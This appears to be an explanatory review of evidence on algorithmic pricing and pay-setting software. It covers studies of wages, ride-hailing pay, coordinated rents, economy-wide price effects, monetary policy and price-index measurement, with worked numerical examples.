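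Pay can bunch around the median without falling on average, because some employers raise pay toward it while others cut pay toward it. If three employers would have paid $18, $20 and $22, and each moves halfway to a median of $20, they pay $19, $20 and $21, and the average is still $20. The average rises if the employers that consult the tool were mostly paying below the market median. Five employers that would have paid $16, $17, $18, $20 and $21 average $18.40. If each moves halfway to the same $20 median, the average is $19.20, an increase of about 4%. Average pay for low-skill jobs in the study rose in this way, since employers had mostly been paying less than the median for them.

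An employer that discovers it is underpaying may raise wages to keep its staff. Before the tool was introduced, only 41% of new low-skill hires in these jobs were still there a year later, and this share rose along with pay.

These estimates measure the effect of giving one more employer one more source of information. In a survey by Cullen and colleagues, 88% of human-resources staff who help set salaries already used some kind of benchmark. The study cannot show what would happen if every employer in a town relied on the same tool. The researchers' theoretical model predicts that average pay would rise. In the model, an employer that barely needs another worker assumes that others are in the same position and offers too little, which lets its rivals hire at low pay too. A shared benchmark corrects this mistake, so employers raise their offers. But in the model no employer has power over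 wages and employers do not coordinate, so it cannot settle whether shared pay data would help them hold wages down.

### Ride-hailing before and after a new pay formula

Pay-setting software is best established on app-based platforms, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026). In ride-hailing, researchers can sometimes compare the passenger's fare with the driver's pay, which gives a rough measure of the markdown.

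Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had used data-protection law to obtain their records. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and then 25%. In early 2023 it introduced a system in London that calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. These are average hourly earnings in the year before and the year after, adjusted for inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs:

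| Hours counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Both rows show roughly the same pay divided by different hours, so they imply that drivers were busy about 60% of the time before the change and 53% after it. Most of the fall in hourly earnings therefore came from longer waits. The new system could have caused the longer waits, since higher fares put off some passengers. But drivers also complained that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, which would have lengthened waits under the old formula too.

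Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but this average counts a cheap trip as much as an expensive one. Take two trips with fares of £10 and £40. If Uber keeps 25% of each, it gets £12.50. If it keeps 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its average share is still 25%, but it gets £17. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger share of higher fares. They estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Missing data weaken this comparison, because the records lack fares for the year before the change and the "before" figure therefore comes from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic. The researchers also do not mention adjusting for inflation, which was high in those years.

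American evidence on individual trips is even more limited. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes Len Sherman's study of three drivers in Florida and Texas who had completed 50,000 trips. They kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar in Uber's early years and about 60 cents after pay cuts in 2019. In many cities, drivers now get less than half. Part of this decline came before Uber introduced its upfront pricing algorithm in 2022, so the algorithm cannot explain all of it.

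Uber's share also depends on which costs one subtracts first. On 100 nearly identical trips by one driver, Uber reported insurance and operating expenses ranging from $13.75 to $50.

### What is missing when everyone switches at once

If a platform moves every driver in a city to a new pay formula on the same day, no drivers remain on the old one for comparison. Binns and colleagues say their study cannot isolate the new formula's effect on pay. Comparing London with cities that switched a few months later might have helped, but Uber never published the dates of the switches, and most of the drivers in the study worked in London.

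When workers are paid per task, researchers can use a published pay formula instead of a comparison group. Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it moved workers to an undisclosed algorithm. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining With The Black-Box*, collected screenshots of workers' pay histories and calculated what the old formula would have paid for the same orders. The average worker earned $0.57 more per order under the new algorithm, but about 42% earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. The calculation is convincing for the 140 workers in the sample, but they were volunteers recruited by labour organisers and may not represent other Shipt workers. The calculation also takes the orders as given, so it misses any change in which orders workers received or how long they waited.

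A rise in pay per trip can be offset if drivers spend more time waiting for passengers. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) found that when Uber raised fares, drivers at first earned more per hour. Drivers then worked longer hours while passengers took fewer trips, and hourly earnings returned to about their old level in roughly two months. For example, a driver who earns $30 per busy hour and is busy 60% of the time makes $18 an hour. If a fare increase raises the $30 to $33 but the busy share falls to 55%, the driver makes $18.15. A study that stopped after two weeks, or measured only pay per trip, would wrongly show a lasting raise.

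When a company changes its pay rules in some markets before others, the later markets can serve as a comparison group. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. Other markets followed three months later. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used Lyft's data on 47 million rides to compare Los Angeles with two neighbouring markets. Drivers in Los Angeles earned more per hour and per trip, and their weekly hours on Lyft rose by 8.6 to 33.3%, depending on the statistical model.

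That range is wide, and drivers who cross the boundary could inflate the estimates. If two markets each have 100 hours of driving and 10 hours move to the one with the guarantee, the markets then differ by 20 hours although total hours are unchanged. Li and colleagues tried to address this with a separate analysis of the border between the markets. Their preliminary results also suggest that drivers who use several apps responded more, so some of the extra hours probably came from Lyft's competitors. The study measures the effect of limiting a pay algorithm and explaining its results, which need not be the reverse of the effect of introducing one.

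Governments can create similar comparisons. Nakamura studies a minimum payment per trip that Indonesia introduced in 2019, with different starting dates in different cities.

### Employers that exchange pay data

The Department of Justice (2022) sued several American poultry producers and WMS, a consulting firm that ran a pay survey for them. The complaint, as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *DOJ secures major settlement with poultry processors and consulting company*, describes data detailed enough to show average hourly wages at individual plants. In a separate case, workers alleged that producers had held down wages since 2000. Hagens Berman, one of the workers' law firms, says that the data company Agri Stats also circulated hourly wage rates from each producer's plants every month.

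The payroll company's benchmark combines pay data from at least five employers and ten employees, so it doesn't show employers what a particular rival pays. Its neutral effect on average pay is therefore weak evidence of how exchanges that do show this affect pay.

The workers' case ended with $398.05 million in settlements, according to Cohen Milstein, another of their law firms. That total is not an estimate of lost wages, because a settlement also reflects each side's chance of winning and the cost of a trial. The workers also alleged that executives had agreed on wages in private meetings, so even a reliable estimate of the losses would combine the effect of the meetings with that of the data.

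### Why wages are harder to measure than prices

An employer's workforce changes over time, unlike a litre of gasoline, which is the same product before and after a station adopts pricing software. Drivers who joined Uber after its new system began earned more per hour than those already there, which raised the average. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. Following the same drivers keeps new arrivals from affecting the average, but it leaves out drivers who quit, and they may have lost the most.

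Payroll records also omit offers that candidates turned down. Suppose an employer would have hired two people at $22 and $18 an hour, and new software cuts both offers by $2. The first candidate accepts $20 and the second refuses $16. The average wage of new hires is still $20, although both offers fell. Cullen and colleagues could not see rejected offers, or vacancies that employers withdrew after checking the benchmark.

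Hours and duties can change along with pay. The benchmarking study converts hourly wages to annual salaries by assuming 40 hours a week all year. If an employer raised the hourly wage by 5% and cut the week from 40 hours to 36, the study would record a 5% raise even though the worker's weekly pay fell by 5.5%. An employer could also raise pay and add duties, and the added duties would not appear in the payroll.

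Anyone can look up the price of gasoline, but employers' records are private, so researchers have had to rely on companies or workers willing to share their data. Workers who volunteer through a campaign group may have had worse experiences than most, and a company can choose which of its pay policies researchers study.

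## Moving from single markets to the whole economy

To estimate what pricing software does to the whole economy's price level, researchers can add up its effects sector by sector:

change in the price level = Σₛ *w*ₛ × *a*ₛ × *e*ₛ + spillovers.

For each sector *s*, *w*ₛ is its share of consumer spending, *a*ₛ is the adopters' share of its sales, and *e*ₛ is the percentage change that the software causes in adopters' prices. Spillovers are the changes in everyone else's prices, including in other sectors. If gasoline makes up 3% of spending, adopters sell a fifth of it, and the software raises their prices by 1%, the price level rises by 0.03 × 0.2 × 1%, or 0.006%.

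Adoption rates and price effects have to be multiplied within each sector before averaging across sectors. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size. In one, adopters make 40% of sales and charge 5% more because of the software. In the other, nobody has adopted it. The price level rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 5%, or 1%. Multiplying the average adoption rate of 20% by the average effect of 2.5% would give only 0.5%.

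### How much rents add

For rents, the extra amount that tenants pay divided by total consumer spending gives the first part of the formula directly. Americans spent $18,833 billion in 2023, according to FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), a table from the St. Louis Fed's database:

| Estimated cost of coordination per apartment | Annual total | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
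| $25 a month (Calder-Wang and Kim's paper) | $1.26 billion | 0.007% |
| $53 a month (their conference slides) | $2.7 billion | 0.014% |
| $70 a month (Council of Economic Advisers) | $3.8 billion | 0.020% |

The price index for US consumer spending rose by 2.6% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Visual Essay* (2026). At that rate, prices rise by 0.007% a day. The three estimates are one-off increases, each equivalent to between one and three days of ordinary inflation.

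The totals are small mainly because adopters' rents are only about 0.5% of consumer spending. The totals also leave out responsive pricing. Using the full 2.7% by which adopters' rents were higher in 2015, instead of only the part due to coordination, gives a total of about 0.013%. For a tenant in one of these buildings, however, $25 a month adds up to $300 a year.

The totals also leave out any rent increases by landlords who don't use the software. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) calls its $3.8 billion a likely lower bound for this reason. Calder-Wang and Kim put the number of rental homes in metropolitan areas at 40.5 million. Landlords use RealPage's products for 4.2 million of them. If rents on the other 36.3 million rose by $5 a month, tenants would pay another $2.2 billion a year, more than the direct cost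 at $25 per apartment. But even if all 40.5 million rents rose by the full $70, the total would be 0.18% of consumer spending.

### The sectors nobody has studied

Economists have good before-and-after evidence for only a small part of what households buy. Suppose the unstudied sectors make up 80% of spending. Their contribution to the price level then depends on two numbers that nobody knows:

| Average effect on adopters' prices | Adopters make 21% of sales | 31% of sales | 50% of sales |
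|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | −0.5% | −0.7% | −1.2% |
| +1% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.4% |
| +3% | +0.5% | +0.7% | +1.2% |

The 21% and 31% are the current and expected adoption rates from the Bank of England survey, and they are shares of firms rather than of sales. Large firms are more likely to adopt pricing software, so adopters' share of sales could well be higher.

At 21% of sales, an average effect of 0.12% in the unstudied sectors would match the Council's entire estimate for rents. That average may not be positive, since the studies of Amazon merchants found effects of about 10% in both directions. The rent studies therefore put almost no limit on the economy-wide effect. A rough estimate for a large sector such as health care or restaurants would narrow the range more than a more precise estimate for apartments.

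Businesses also buy from one another. If pricing software raises freight rates, groceries may cost more even in shops that set their prices by hand. This effect is a spillover in the formula. A study comparing grocery shops that use the software with those that don't would not detect it, because both pay the higher freight rates.

### The missing intercept

Even a good study of every sector would miss any effect that pricing software has on all markets equally. Comparisons between markets remove such effects, and some of the software's effects may be of this kind. Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem.

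*From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides, explains it with government spending in different regions. The same algebra works for pricing software. Let *y*ᵢₜ be the logarithm of prices in town *i* in year *t*, *x*ᵢₜ the software's penetration in that town, and *X*ₜ its average penetration across the country:

*y*ᵢₜ = *α* + *β*·*x*ᵢₜ + *γ*·*X*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ.

Here *β* is the effect of a town's own penetration, and *γ* is the effect that national penetration has on every town. Averaging over all towns gives the effect on the country's price level:

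Δ*Y* = (*β* + *γ*) × Δ*X*.

But a regression with one constant per year cannot estimate *γ*. In each year, *X*ₜ is the same for every town, so the constant for that year absorbs *γ*·*X*ₜ. The researcher estimates *β* correctly, but multiplying it by Δ*X* gives a wrong estimate for the country.

Suppose penetration rises from zero to 40% in half of all towns and stays at zero in the rest, so the national average rises to 20%. Let *β* be 5%:

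| Price change | *γ* = −4% | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = +4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with the software | +1.2% | +2.0% | +2.8% |
| Towns without it | −0.8% | 0 | +0.8% |
| Difference between them | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| National average | +0.2% | +1.0% | +1.8% |

The comparison between towns gives the same result in all three cases. Scaling that result up to the whole economy gives 5% × 20%, or 1%, which is right only if *γ* is zero.

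Several things could make *γ* negative. A food wholesaler with better forecasts may waste less and cut its prices in every town it supplies. Tenants who pay more rent in Seattle have less to spend on furniture and holidays, which lowers demand elsewhere. And if software pushes up inflation, the central bank may raise interest rates, which holds down prices even in towns where no one uses the software. *γ* would be positive if national chains responded to adopters in some towns by raising their prices in every town.

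Comparing whole towns, or using distant sellers as controls, accounts for local rivals' reactions. Neither method helps measure effects across the whole economy, because changes in interest rates affect distant sellers too.

The same difficulty arises in well-known research. The slides cite Autor, Dorn and Hanson's finding that import competition explains a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment. That figure comes from multiplying a coefficient estimated across regions by the total growth in Chinese imports. According to the slides, this is valid only under strong assumptions.

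### Filling the gap with a model

The regional data contain no information about *γ* once the regression includes yearly constants, so researchers have to get *γ* another way. One option is to use a full model of the economy, with equations for how households spend, how firms set prices and wages, and how the central bank responds. A researcher can enter the estimated effect on adopters and use the model to calculate *γ*. The result then depends on all of those equations, including ones that have little to do with pricing software.

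A less demanding option is to borrow *γ* from a different event. Wolf (2021) does this for stimulus checks in *The Missing Intercept*. Studies of individual households show how much of a check they spend, but not how that spending affects everyone else. Wolf works out when an equal rise in government spending would have the same wider effects. Roughly, households and the government must buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate, and people's willingness to work must respond in the same way to both events. The timing, the financing and the central bank's behaviour must also match. Economists can then estimate the wider effects from historical data on government spending. Those data suggest that a dollar of government spending raises output by about a dollar, with little effect on private spending, so the missing intercept is close to zero. Wolf (2023) illustrates this with the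 tax rebates of 2008.

That zero does not apply to pricing software, because a check changes how much people spend, while software can change what firms charge at a given cost. Researchers would need a national event that raised prices relative to costs in a similar way. An increase in value-added tax might be the closest, but the extra money goes to the government rather than to firms' owners, who may spend it differently.

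Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a statistical method that estimates local and aggregate effects together, and apply it to government spending and stock-market wealth, which both vary a lot from year to year. The penetration of pricing algorithms has mostly risen, along with online shopping, market concentration and much else, so its national effect would be hard to separate from theirs. *From Cross-section to Aggregates* speculates that no general solution exists and that each application will need its own.

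### Job advertisements as a measure of adoption

An economy-wide estimate also needs adoption data for every sector. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, infer them from job advertisements. Their source, the company Lightcast, collects advertisements from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites, which covers an estimated 60 to 70% of all US vacancies. They count an advertisement as an AI pricing job if it meets two conditions:

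1. It asks for at least one skill from a list that includes machine learning, neural networks and text mining.
2. It contains the word "pricing" in the title, the required skills or the description.

Of 339 million job advertisements between 2010 and early 2024, about 2.7 million mentioned pricing and 24,461 met both conditions. The researchers classify a firm as an adopter from its first such advertisement. They measure how intensively it uses AI pricing by the AI share of all the pricing jobs it has advertised so far.

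The measure applies one definition to thousands of firms over 14 years, which no study of a single market can do. But it records a firm's attempts to hire people who build pricing systems, and most users of pricing software never try to hire such people. A landlord can subscribe to YieldStar, and an Amazon merchant can rent a repricer, without employing a data scientist. The measure would miss most of the adopters in the studies of rents, gasoline and Amazon merchants. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it undercounts firms that buy from vendors, especially small ones. It also misses firms that move existing staff to pricing work.

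Other firms may be counted as adopters by mistake. The Kansas City Fed reports that Deloitte, a consultancy, has the most AI pricing jobs, and it presumably hires many of these people to work on its clients' prices. JPMorgan Chase is seventh, and a bank hiring a machine-learning specialist to value derivatives could meet both conditions without changing any price that consumers pay. Adams and colleagues get similar results on firm growth when they exclude finance, technology and business-services firms, so these cases do not account for their findings.

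As a check, they compared the measure with Uber's public announcements. Uber automated its surge pricing around 2012, and its AI pricing advertisements appeared in 2013. The number of these advertisements rose sharply after 2018, when newspapers were reporting on Uber's use of behavioural data to set fares. The timing roughly matches, but Uber builds its own software, which makes it the easiest kind of firm to detect with this measure.

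### Sales, markups and stock prices

Adams and colleagues then linked the advertisements to the accounts of listed American companies. These are the differences in growth from 2010 to 2023 associated with a 1-point larger increase in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs. An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from zero at the 5% level:

| Outcome | All firms | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
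|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +1.1%* | +0.4% | +1.7%* | +3.2%* |
| Employment | +0.9%* | +0.2% | +0.8% | +3.0%* |
| Markup | +0.3%* | −0.2% | +1.2%* | −0.2% |

(The Kansas City Fed's summary gives nearly 3% for employment, which matches the figure for the largest firms rather than the average.)

All of these are correlations. Adams and colleagues argue that comparing changes within firms rules out the main alternative explanations, but this removes only constant differences between firms. A company growing quickly for some other reason, such as a popular product, will hire more people of every kind, including pricing specialists. Adams and colleagues also caution that adopting AI pricing without other changes to the business would not directly produce this growth.

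The result for markups is the most relevant to the price level, but it is fragile. It comes entirely from the middle third of firms by size. Among the largest third, which make most of the sales, the estimate is slightly below zero. The regression also includes most firms four times, once for each quarter. If the standard errors treat these as separate observations, the results look more certain than they are.

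The markup here is sales divided by the cost of goods sold, an accounting category rather than the cost of producing one more unit. If a retailer replaces shop-floor staff whose wages count as cost of goods sold with data scientists whose salaries count as overhead, its measured markup rises even if its prices stay the same.

The test with stock prices is better designed. When the Federal Reserve announces a decision on interest rates, investors have already priced in what they expected, so the market's movement in the surrounding half hour measures the surprise. Adams and colleagues compared firms' stock returns on the days of 81 announcements from 2010 to 2019. After a surprise quarter-point cut, the average stock rose by 2.5 to 3%. The stock of a firm with an AI pricing share of about 15%, like Amazon's, rose by roughly 1 percentage point more than that of a firm with none.

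No firm adopts pricing software in the half hour around an announcement, so the surprise cannot have caused the adoption. But the firms that had already adopted it differ from those that hadn't. Investors may value them for profits far in the future, which would make their stocks more sensitive to interest rates whatever software they use. The result held when Adams and colleagues controlled for firms' size, age and productivity, and for how often each industry changes its prices. It is still a correlation between AI pricing and sensitivity to interest rates, though it is more persuasive than the growth figures.

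When they separated cuts from increases, only surprise increases had a significantly larger effect on adopters. This fits poorly with their theoretical model, in which firms with AI pricing gain more when demand rises.

### The San Francisco Fed's test with prices

Stock returns are weak evidence of what shoppers pay. *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (Avaradi, Liu and Zhao, 2026) uses the same kind of job data to study prices directly. In its sample, the share of pricing jobs that require AI skills rose from 0.12% in 2010 to 3% in 2025.

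Their question was whether prices in industries that use more AI pricing respond more strongly to interest rates. They added up AI pricing jobs by industry and combined them with industry price indices and quarterly interest-rate surprises from 2010 to 2019. Then they estimated a separate regression for each horizon *h*, from the quarter of the surprise to 12 quarters later. In simplified form,

price changeᵢ(*h*) = common response(*h*) × surprise + *b*(*h*) × surprise × AI shareᵢ + other terms.

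The coefficient *b*(*h*) measures the extra response in industries with more AI pricing. Two years after a surprise tightening of 1 percentage point, prices had fallen by an extra 0.17% in an industry with an AI share one standard deviation (1.7 points) above average. If prices in the average industry fell from 100 to 98, prices in the industry with more AI pricing would fall to 97.83. The gap was largest after about 10 quarters. Avaradi and colleagues describe the gap as statistically significant but economically small, and their chart shows a 90% confidence band, which is less strict than the usual 95%.

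This is weak evidence that AI pricing makes prices more responsive, because the surprises were tiny. In the series that Adams and colleagues used for the same years, a typical announcement moved the one-year interest rate by about 0.03 points, and the largest moved it by about 0.08. The figure for a 1-point tightening is therefore extrapolated far beyond any surprise in that series. A surprise of 0.03 points would imply an extra fall of about 0.005%, which is very hard to detect in 40 quarters of industry prices. The Federal Reserve also kept its main interest rate close to zero for most of that time, so many of the surprises concerned its future plans.

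Industries with a lot of AI pricing differ in other ways too. They include transportation, where prices depend heavily on fuel, which may become cheaper after a tightening. Airlines were changing their fares constantly long before machine learning. The stock-price test adjusted for how often each industry normally changes its prices, but Avaradi and colleagues do not mention making the same adjustment.

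The timing is also odd, because if software only makes prices adjust sooner, the gap should open quickly and then close as the slower industries catch up. Suppose two industries both need to cut prices by 2%, and one does so in a single quarter while the other takes six. The gap is largest in the first quarter and gone by the sixth. A gap that keeps growing for two and a half years looks more like a lasting difference between the industries, although faster adjustment could also produce one if demand kept weakening all that time.

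Avaradi and colleagues conclude that wider adoption would amplify the effect of interest rates on inflation. If so, the Federal Reserve could lower inflation with less damage to employment. Their test compares industries with one another, though, so it also has a missing intercept and cannot show whether prices in the economy as a whole would respond more to interest rates.

### Why inflation may be the wrong place to look

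A central bank with an inflation target will try to offset anything that persistently pushes inflation away from the target. If software raises markups by 2% over ten years, it adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation, which the central bank can cancel with slightly higher interest rates, but the higher markups remain.

The effects would then show up in what wages can buy. If a firm's workers earn $20 an hour and make ten units an hour, each unit costs $2, and a 20% markup brings the price to $2.40. An hour's pay then buys 8.33 units. If software raises the price by 2%, to about $2.45, an hour's pay buys only 8.17 units. If the central bank instead holds the price at $2.40, wages would have to end up at $19.61 instead of $20, and an hour's pay would again buy 8.17 units. The workers lose the same purchasing power in both cases, although inflation differs.

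Lombardelli and Patel note that a series of innovations in how firms use customer data would raise inflation for longer than a single one. But each innovation would have to raise markups further, and at some point customers would stop buying. They also expect software to fill empty hotel rooms and airline seats, which should lower costs over time.

Pricing algorithms could change relative prices without changing the average. If software raises rents by 2% and lowers grocery prices enough to offset this in the index, measured inflation is zero, but households that spend half their income on rent are still worse off.

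The evidence is strongest on the speed of pass-through. According to Savagar and colleagues, the average time that American retailers keep a price fixed roughly halved in about a decade, and other studies find that changes in exchange rates and gas prices reach online sellers' prices faster and more fully. If costs rise by 6% and firms eventually pass all of it on, prices rise by about 0.5% a month when firms take a year to do so and by 3% a month when they take two months. The price level ends up the same, but with the faster pass-through the annual inflation rate reaches 6% after two months instead of twelve.

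### Does software make inflation more sensitive to the economy?

Economists describe how strongly inflation reacts to economic conditions with the Phillips curve. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses a version based on firms' costs:

inflation = *λ* × cost pressure + *d* × expected inflation.

Cost pressure is how far firms' costs, relative to prices, are above the level they would have if all prices were fully flexible. The discount factor *d* is slightly below 1. The slope is

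*λ* = [(1 − *θ*) / *θ*] × (1 − *d*·*θ*) × (1 − *Ω*) × *Θ*,

where *θ* is the share of firms that leave their price unchanged in a given quarter, and *Ω*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms put on rivals' prices rather than their own costs. *Θ* is at most 1 and is lower when an expansion raises all firms' costs together, which weakens each firm's reason to change its price relative to the others.

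Software that makes repricing cheap lowers *θ* and steepens the curve. Software that watches rivals may raise *Ω* and flatten it. With *d* at 0.99 and *Θ* at 1:

| Share of firms not repricing in a quarter (*θ*) | Weight on rivals' prices (*Ω*) | Slope (*λ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Lenzu concludes that the net effect is ambiguous. AI may help large firms most and strengthen their market power, or it may help shoppers compare prices and weaken it. But the formula suggests that the effect of more frequent repricing will usually outweigh the effect of more weight on rivals. In the example, that weight has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.9 to cancel the effect of faster repricing. A firm that waits to see what its rivals do delays its response by a few rounds of repricing, which takes months if firms reprice quarterly but only hours if they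 reprice every few minutes.

AI might also change the curve in ways other than making repricing cheaper. Lenzu points out that better forecasts and stock control could let firms meet a surge in demand without their costs rising much, which would make inflation less sensitive to a boom. In the first years of adoption, however, reorganising could make firms less efficient and raise their costs.

Lombardelli and Patel find little evidence so far that current pricing strategies have materially changed the slope of the Phillips curve. A steeper curve would make inflation rise more in booms and fall more in slumps, but it would not by itself raise average inflation.

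The main argument for a lasting effect on inflation is that pricing algorithms may change people's expectations. Households notice price increases more than price cuts, and their sense of inflation depends heavily on food prices, which firms often change weekly or daily. In a Bank of England survey, 44% of households expected to pay more in the coming years because some firms use technology to set prices dynamically, while 8% expected to pay less and 29% expected no difference. If people respond by demanding higher wages, prices could rise partly because people expected them to. But the question was about the prices people expected to pay, and someone can expect a one-off increase without expecting prices to rise faster every year. Lombardelli and Patel also observe that passengers understand peak and off-peak rail fares well, so fluctuating prices need not confuse people.

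Savagar and colleagues describe another possibility, from a model by Blanco and colleagues (2024). When inflation is high, more firms change their prices, which pushes inflation up further and leads still more firms to change theirs. Cheap repricing might strengthen this cycle. Its effect would then matter mostly after a large shock, and a comparison using data from the calm years before 2020 would have little chance of detecting it.

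### How dynamic and personalised prices strain the index

Britain's consumer price index has traditionally relied on prices that statisticians sample once a month. This works well if each price stays the same between collections and everyone pays it. But if a product's price changes every hour, a monthly sample records at most 12 of its prices a year, so it understates how often prices change and how much they vary, as Savagar and colleagues note.

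Collecting prices at the same time each day can also show a change in the average price that did not happen. Suppose a shop charges $100 all day, then installs software that charges $95 in the morning and $105 in the evening. If sales are evenly divided between the two, customers still pay $100 on average, but a price collector who always comes in the morning records a 5% fall. The error happens once per product, but if many shops install such software over several years, the errors could look like a trend.

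Hotel rooms and air fares already add a lot of noise to the monthly figures. The Bank of England leaves both out of the measure of core services inflation that it uses to judge underlying pressure. This makes the trend easier to see, but it omits the sectors where pricing software is most established.

Personalised prices raise the harder question of what "the price" is. Suppose two customers each pay $10 for a product. The seller then charges one $12 and the other $8, and wins a third customer, who could not afford it before, with an offer of $6. Statisticians could reasonably report three different results:

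- The average price paid falls from $10 to $8.67, or by 13%.
- The average for the two original customers does not change.
- The listed price, if it is the $12 offer, rises by 20%.

An index meant to track the cost of buying the same things should use the second result, which requires following individual customers over time. Records of total sales and quantities give only the first.

Statisticians are moving towards such records. In March 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics began using weekly scanner data from retailers with about half of the grocery market. The data include loyalty-card prices and personal discounts, which the old method missed. Lombardelli and Patel cite an early analysis in which the new data would have lowered headline inflation by an average of 0.03 percentage points between January 2022 and June 2025, but raised it by about 0.1 points in the months when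 food inflation was especially high. Since 2023 the office has also published separate indices for different types of households, though these reflect differences in what each type buys more than differences in what each person pays for the same item.

A revision of 0.03 points is small for a central bank, but it is larger than the highest of the three estimates of how much coordinated rents add to the American price level. Nobody could therefore detect the effect of coordinated rents by looking at the index alone.

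## Getting access to prices, quantities and code

An ideal study of pricing software would hold five things for every sale, from adopters and non-adopters alike:

- the price the buyer paid, after discounts
- the quantity sold
- the seller's cost of supplying one more unit
- the price the software recommended, and whether the seller charged it
- which software the seller used, and since when

Economists almost never see the prices that pricing software recommends. Suppose a building's rents rise by $30 in the month that its new manager installs the software. The increase belongs in an estimate of the software's effect if the software recommended it, but not if the manager overrode a recommendation to leave rents unchanged.

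Vendors already hold much of this information. According to the Justice Department's complaint, as summarised in *Apartment Pricing in the Era of AI, Algorithms, and Big Data* (McQuade, 2025), RealPage's records include the listed rent, the final rent after discounts and the length of each lease. They cover customers of RealPage's other products as well as users of its pricing software. RealPage could therefore compare adopters with non-adopters using the rents tenants agreed to pay, while outsiders have to combine poorer sources.

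### What each source supplies

| Source | Coverage | Frequency | Access | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fuel-price reports | About 15,000 stations, three fuels, since August 2013 | Every price change | Public, but consumer apps need approval to use live data | Quantities, costs, discounts, software |
| Commercial rent database (Moody's REIS) | 7.2 million apartments in 50 US metropolitan areas in 2019 | Yearly, in the data used for the rent study | Paid licence | Final rents, costs, software |
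| Scraped online prices | Any website a program can read | Hourly or faster | Cheap, but sites may block the program | Quantities, costs, personal offers, software |
| Supermarket scanner data | Retailers with about half of the British grocery market | Weekly | Agreement with the retailer, or a paid licence | Costs, software, many small shops |
| Official price-index microdata | A sample of goods and services from the whole economy | Mostly monthly | Free for many items in Britain, approved researchers only in the US | Quantities, costs, software, changes within the month |
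| Court documents | Firms involved in a lawsuit | Irregular | Free or cheap, but often redacted | Complete records, firms that nobody sued |

The number of stations comes from the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's Federal Cartel Office, and the start date comes from its *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. FIM-Portal, a German directory of government services, describes the approval process. The European Commission notes that Germany's fuel-price statistics leave out discounts. A driver with a loyalty card may therefore pay less than the recorded price.

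Scanner data come closest to the ideal, because they record both what shoppers paid and how much they bought. Price-index microdata are the only source that covers the whole economy, but outsiders usually can't identify the seller and so can't match it to a list of firms that use pricing algorithms. A statistical office could do the matching itself. Only court documents contain information about what the algorithms recommend.

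None of the first five sources includes costs, so Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer them from a model in their rent study. They also had to combine their rent database with their own list of adopters, two sources of household data and a register of building owners. Each added source takes money or time, and each match between sources can introduce errors.

### What scraped prices hide

A scraping program usually visits a website as an anonymous new visitor and records the list price. Suppose a shop charges everyone $10, then installs software that raises the list price to $11 and gives half of its customers a $3 coupon. If both halves buy equal amounts, the average price paid falls 5%, to $9.50, but the program records a 10% increase. Comparing the shop with non-adopters would not remove this error, because the error begins when the shop adopts the software.

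The FTC's (2025) summaries of its staff's research give hypothetical examples of other ways to target customers. An office-supplies chain might show visitors the prices of their nearest store, so a program that runs in one city would collect only that city's prices. A pharmacy might leave regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway. A shop might show new parents its more expensive baby thermometers first.

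Even perfect price data would not show the effect on the parents. If two thermometers cost $15 and $30 throughout, but the share of buyers who choose the expensive one rises from 20% to 50%, average spending rises 25%, from $18 to $22.50. A price index would rightly show no increase, but parents who would have been just as happy with the cheaper model have lost money.

Comparing what several shoppers see can reveal some personalized offers. In *Groundwork’s President and CEO Reacts to FTC’s New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026), the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative says it found that the grocery-delivery company Instacart charged shoppers different prices for the same item from the same store. Instacart later ended the practice. The FTC had demanded details of Eversight, Instacart's software for testing prices, according to Vimal's *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart’s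 AI-led pricing tool* (2025).

Records of those tests would be valuable to economists. If Eversight assigned prices at random, Instacart could calculate how much each price increase reduced sales without an instrumental variable. Outsiders could see that the prices differed, but not how sales responded.

### Why economists know so much about gasoline

Clark, Ershov and their co-authors needed minute-by-minute prices to identify adopters and measure how margins changed, and German law made those prices public. Economists chose the German market largely for this reason. When Calder-Wang and Kim reviewed earlier research, the German study was the only empirical work on algorithmic collusion they knew of.

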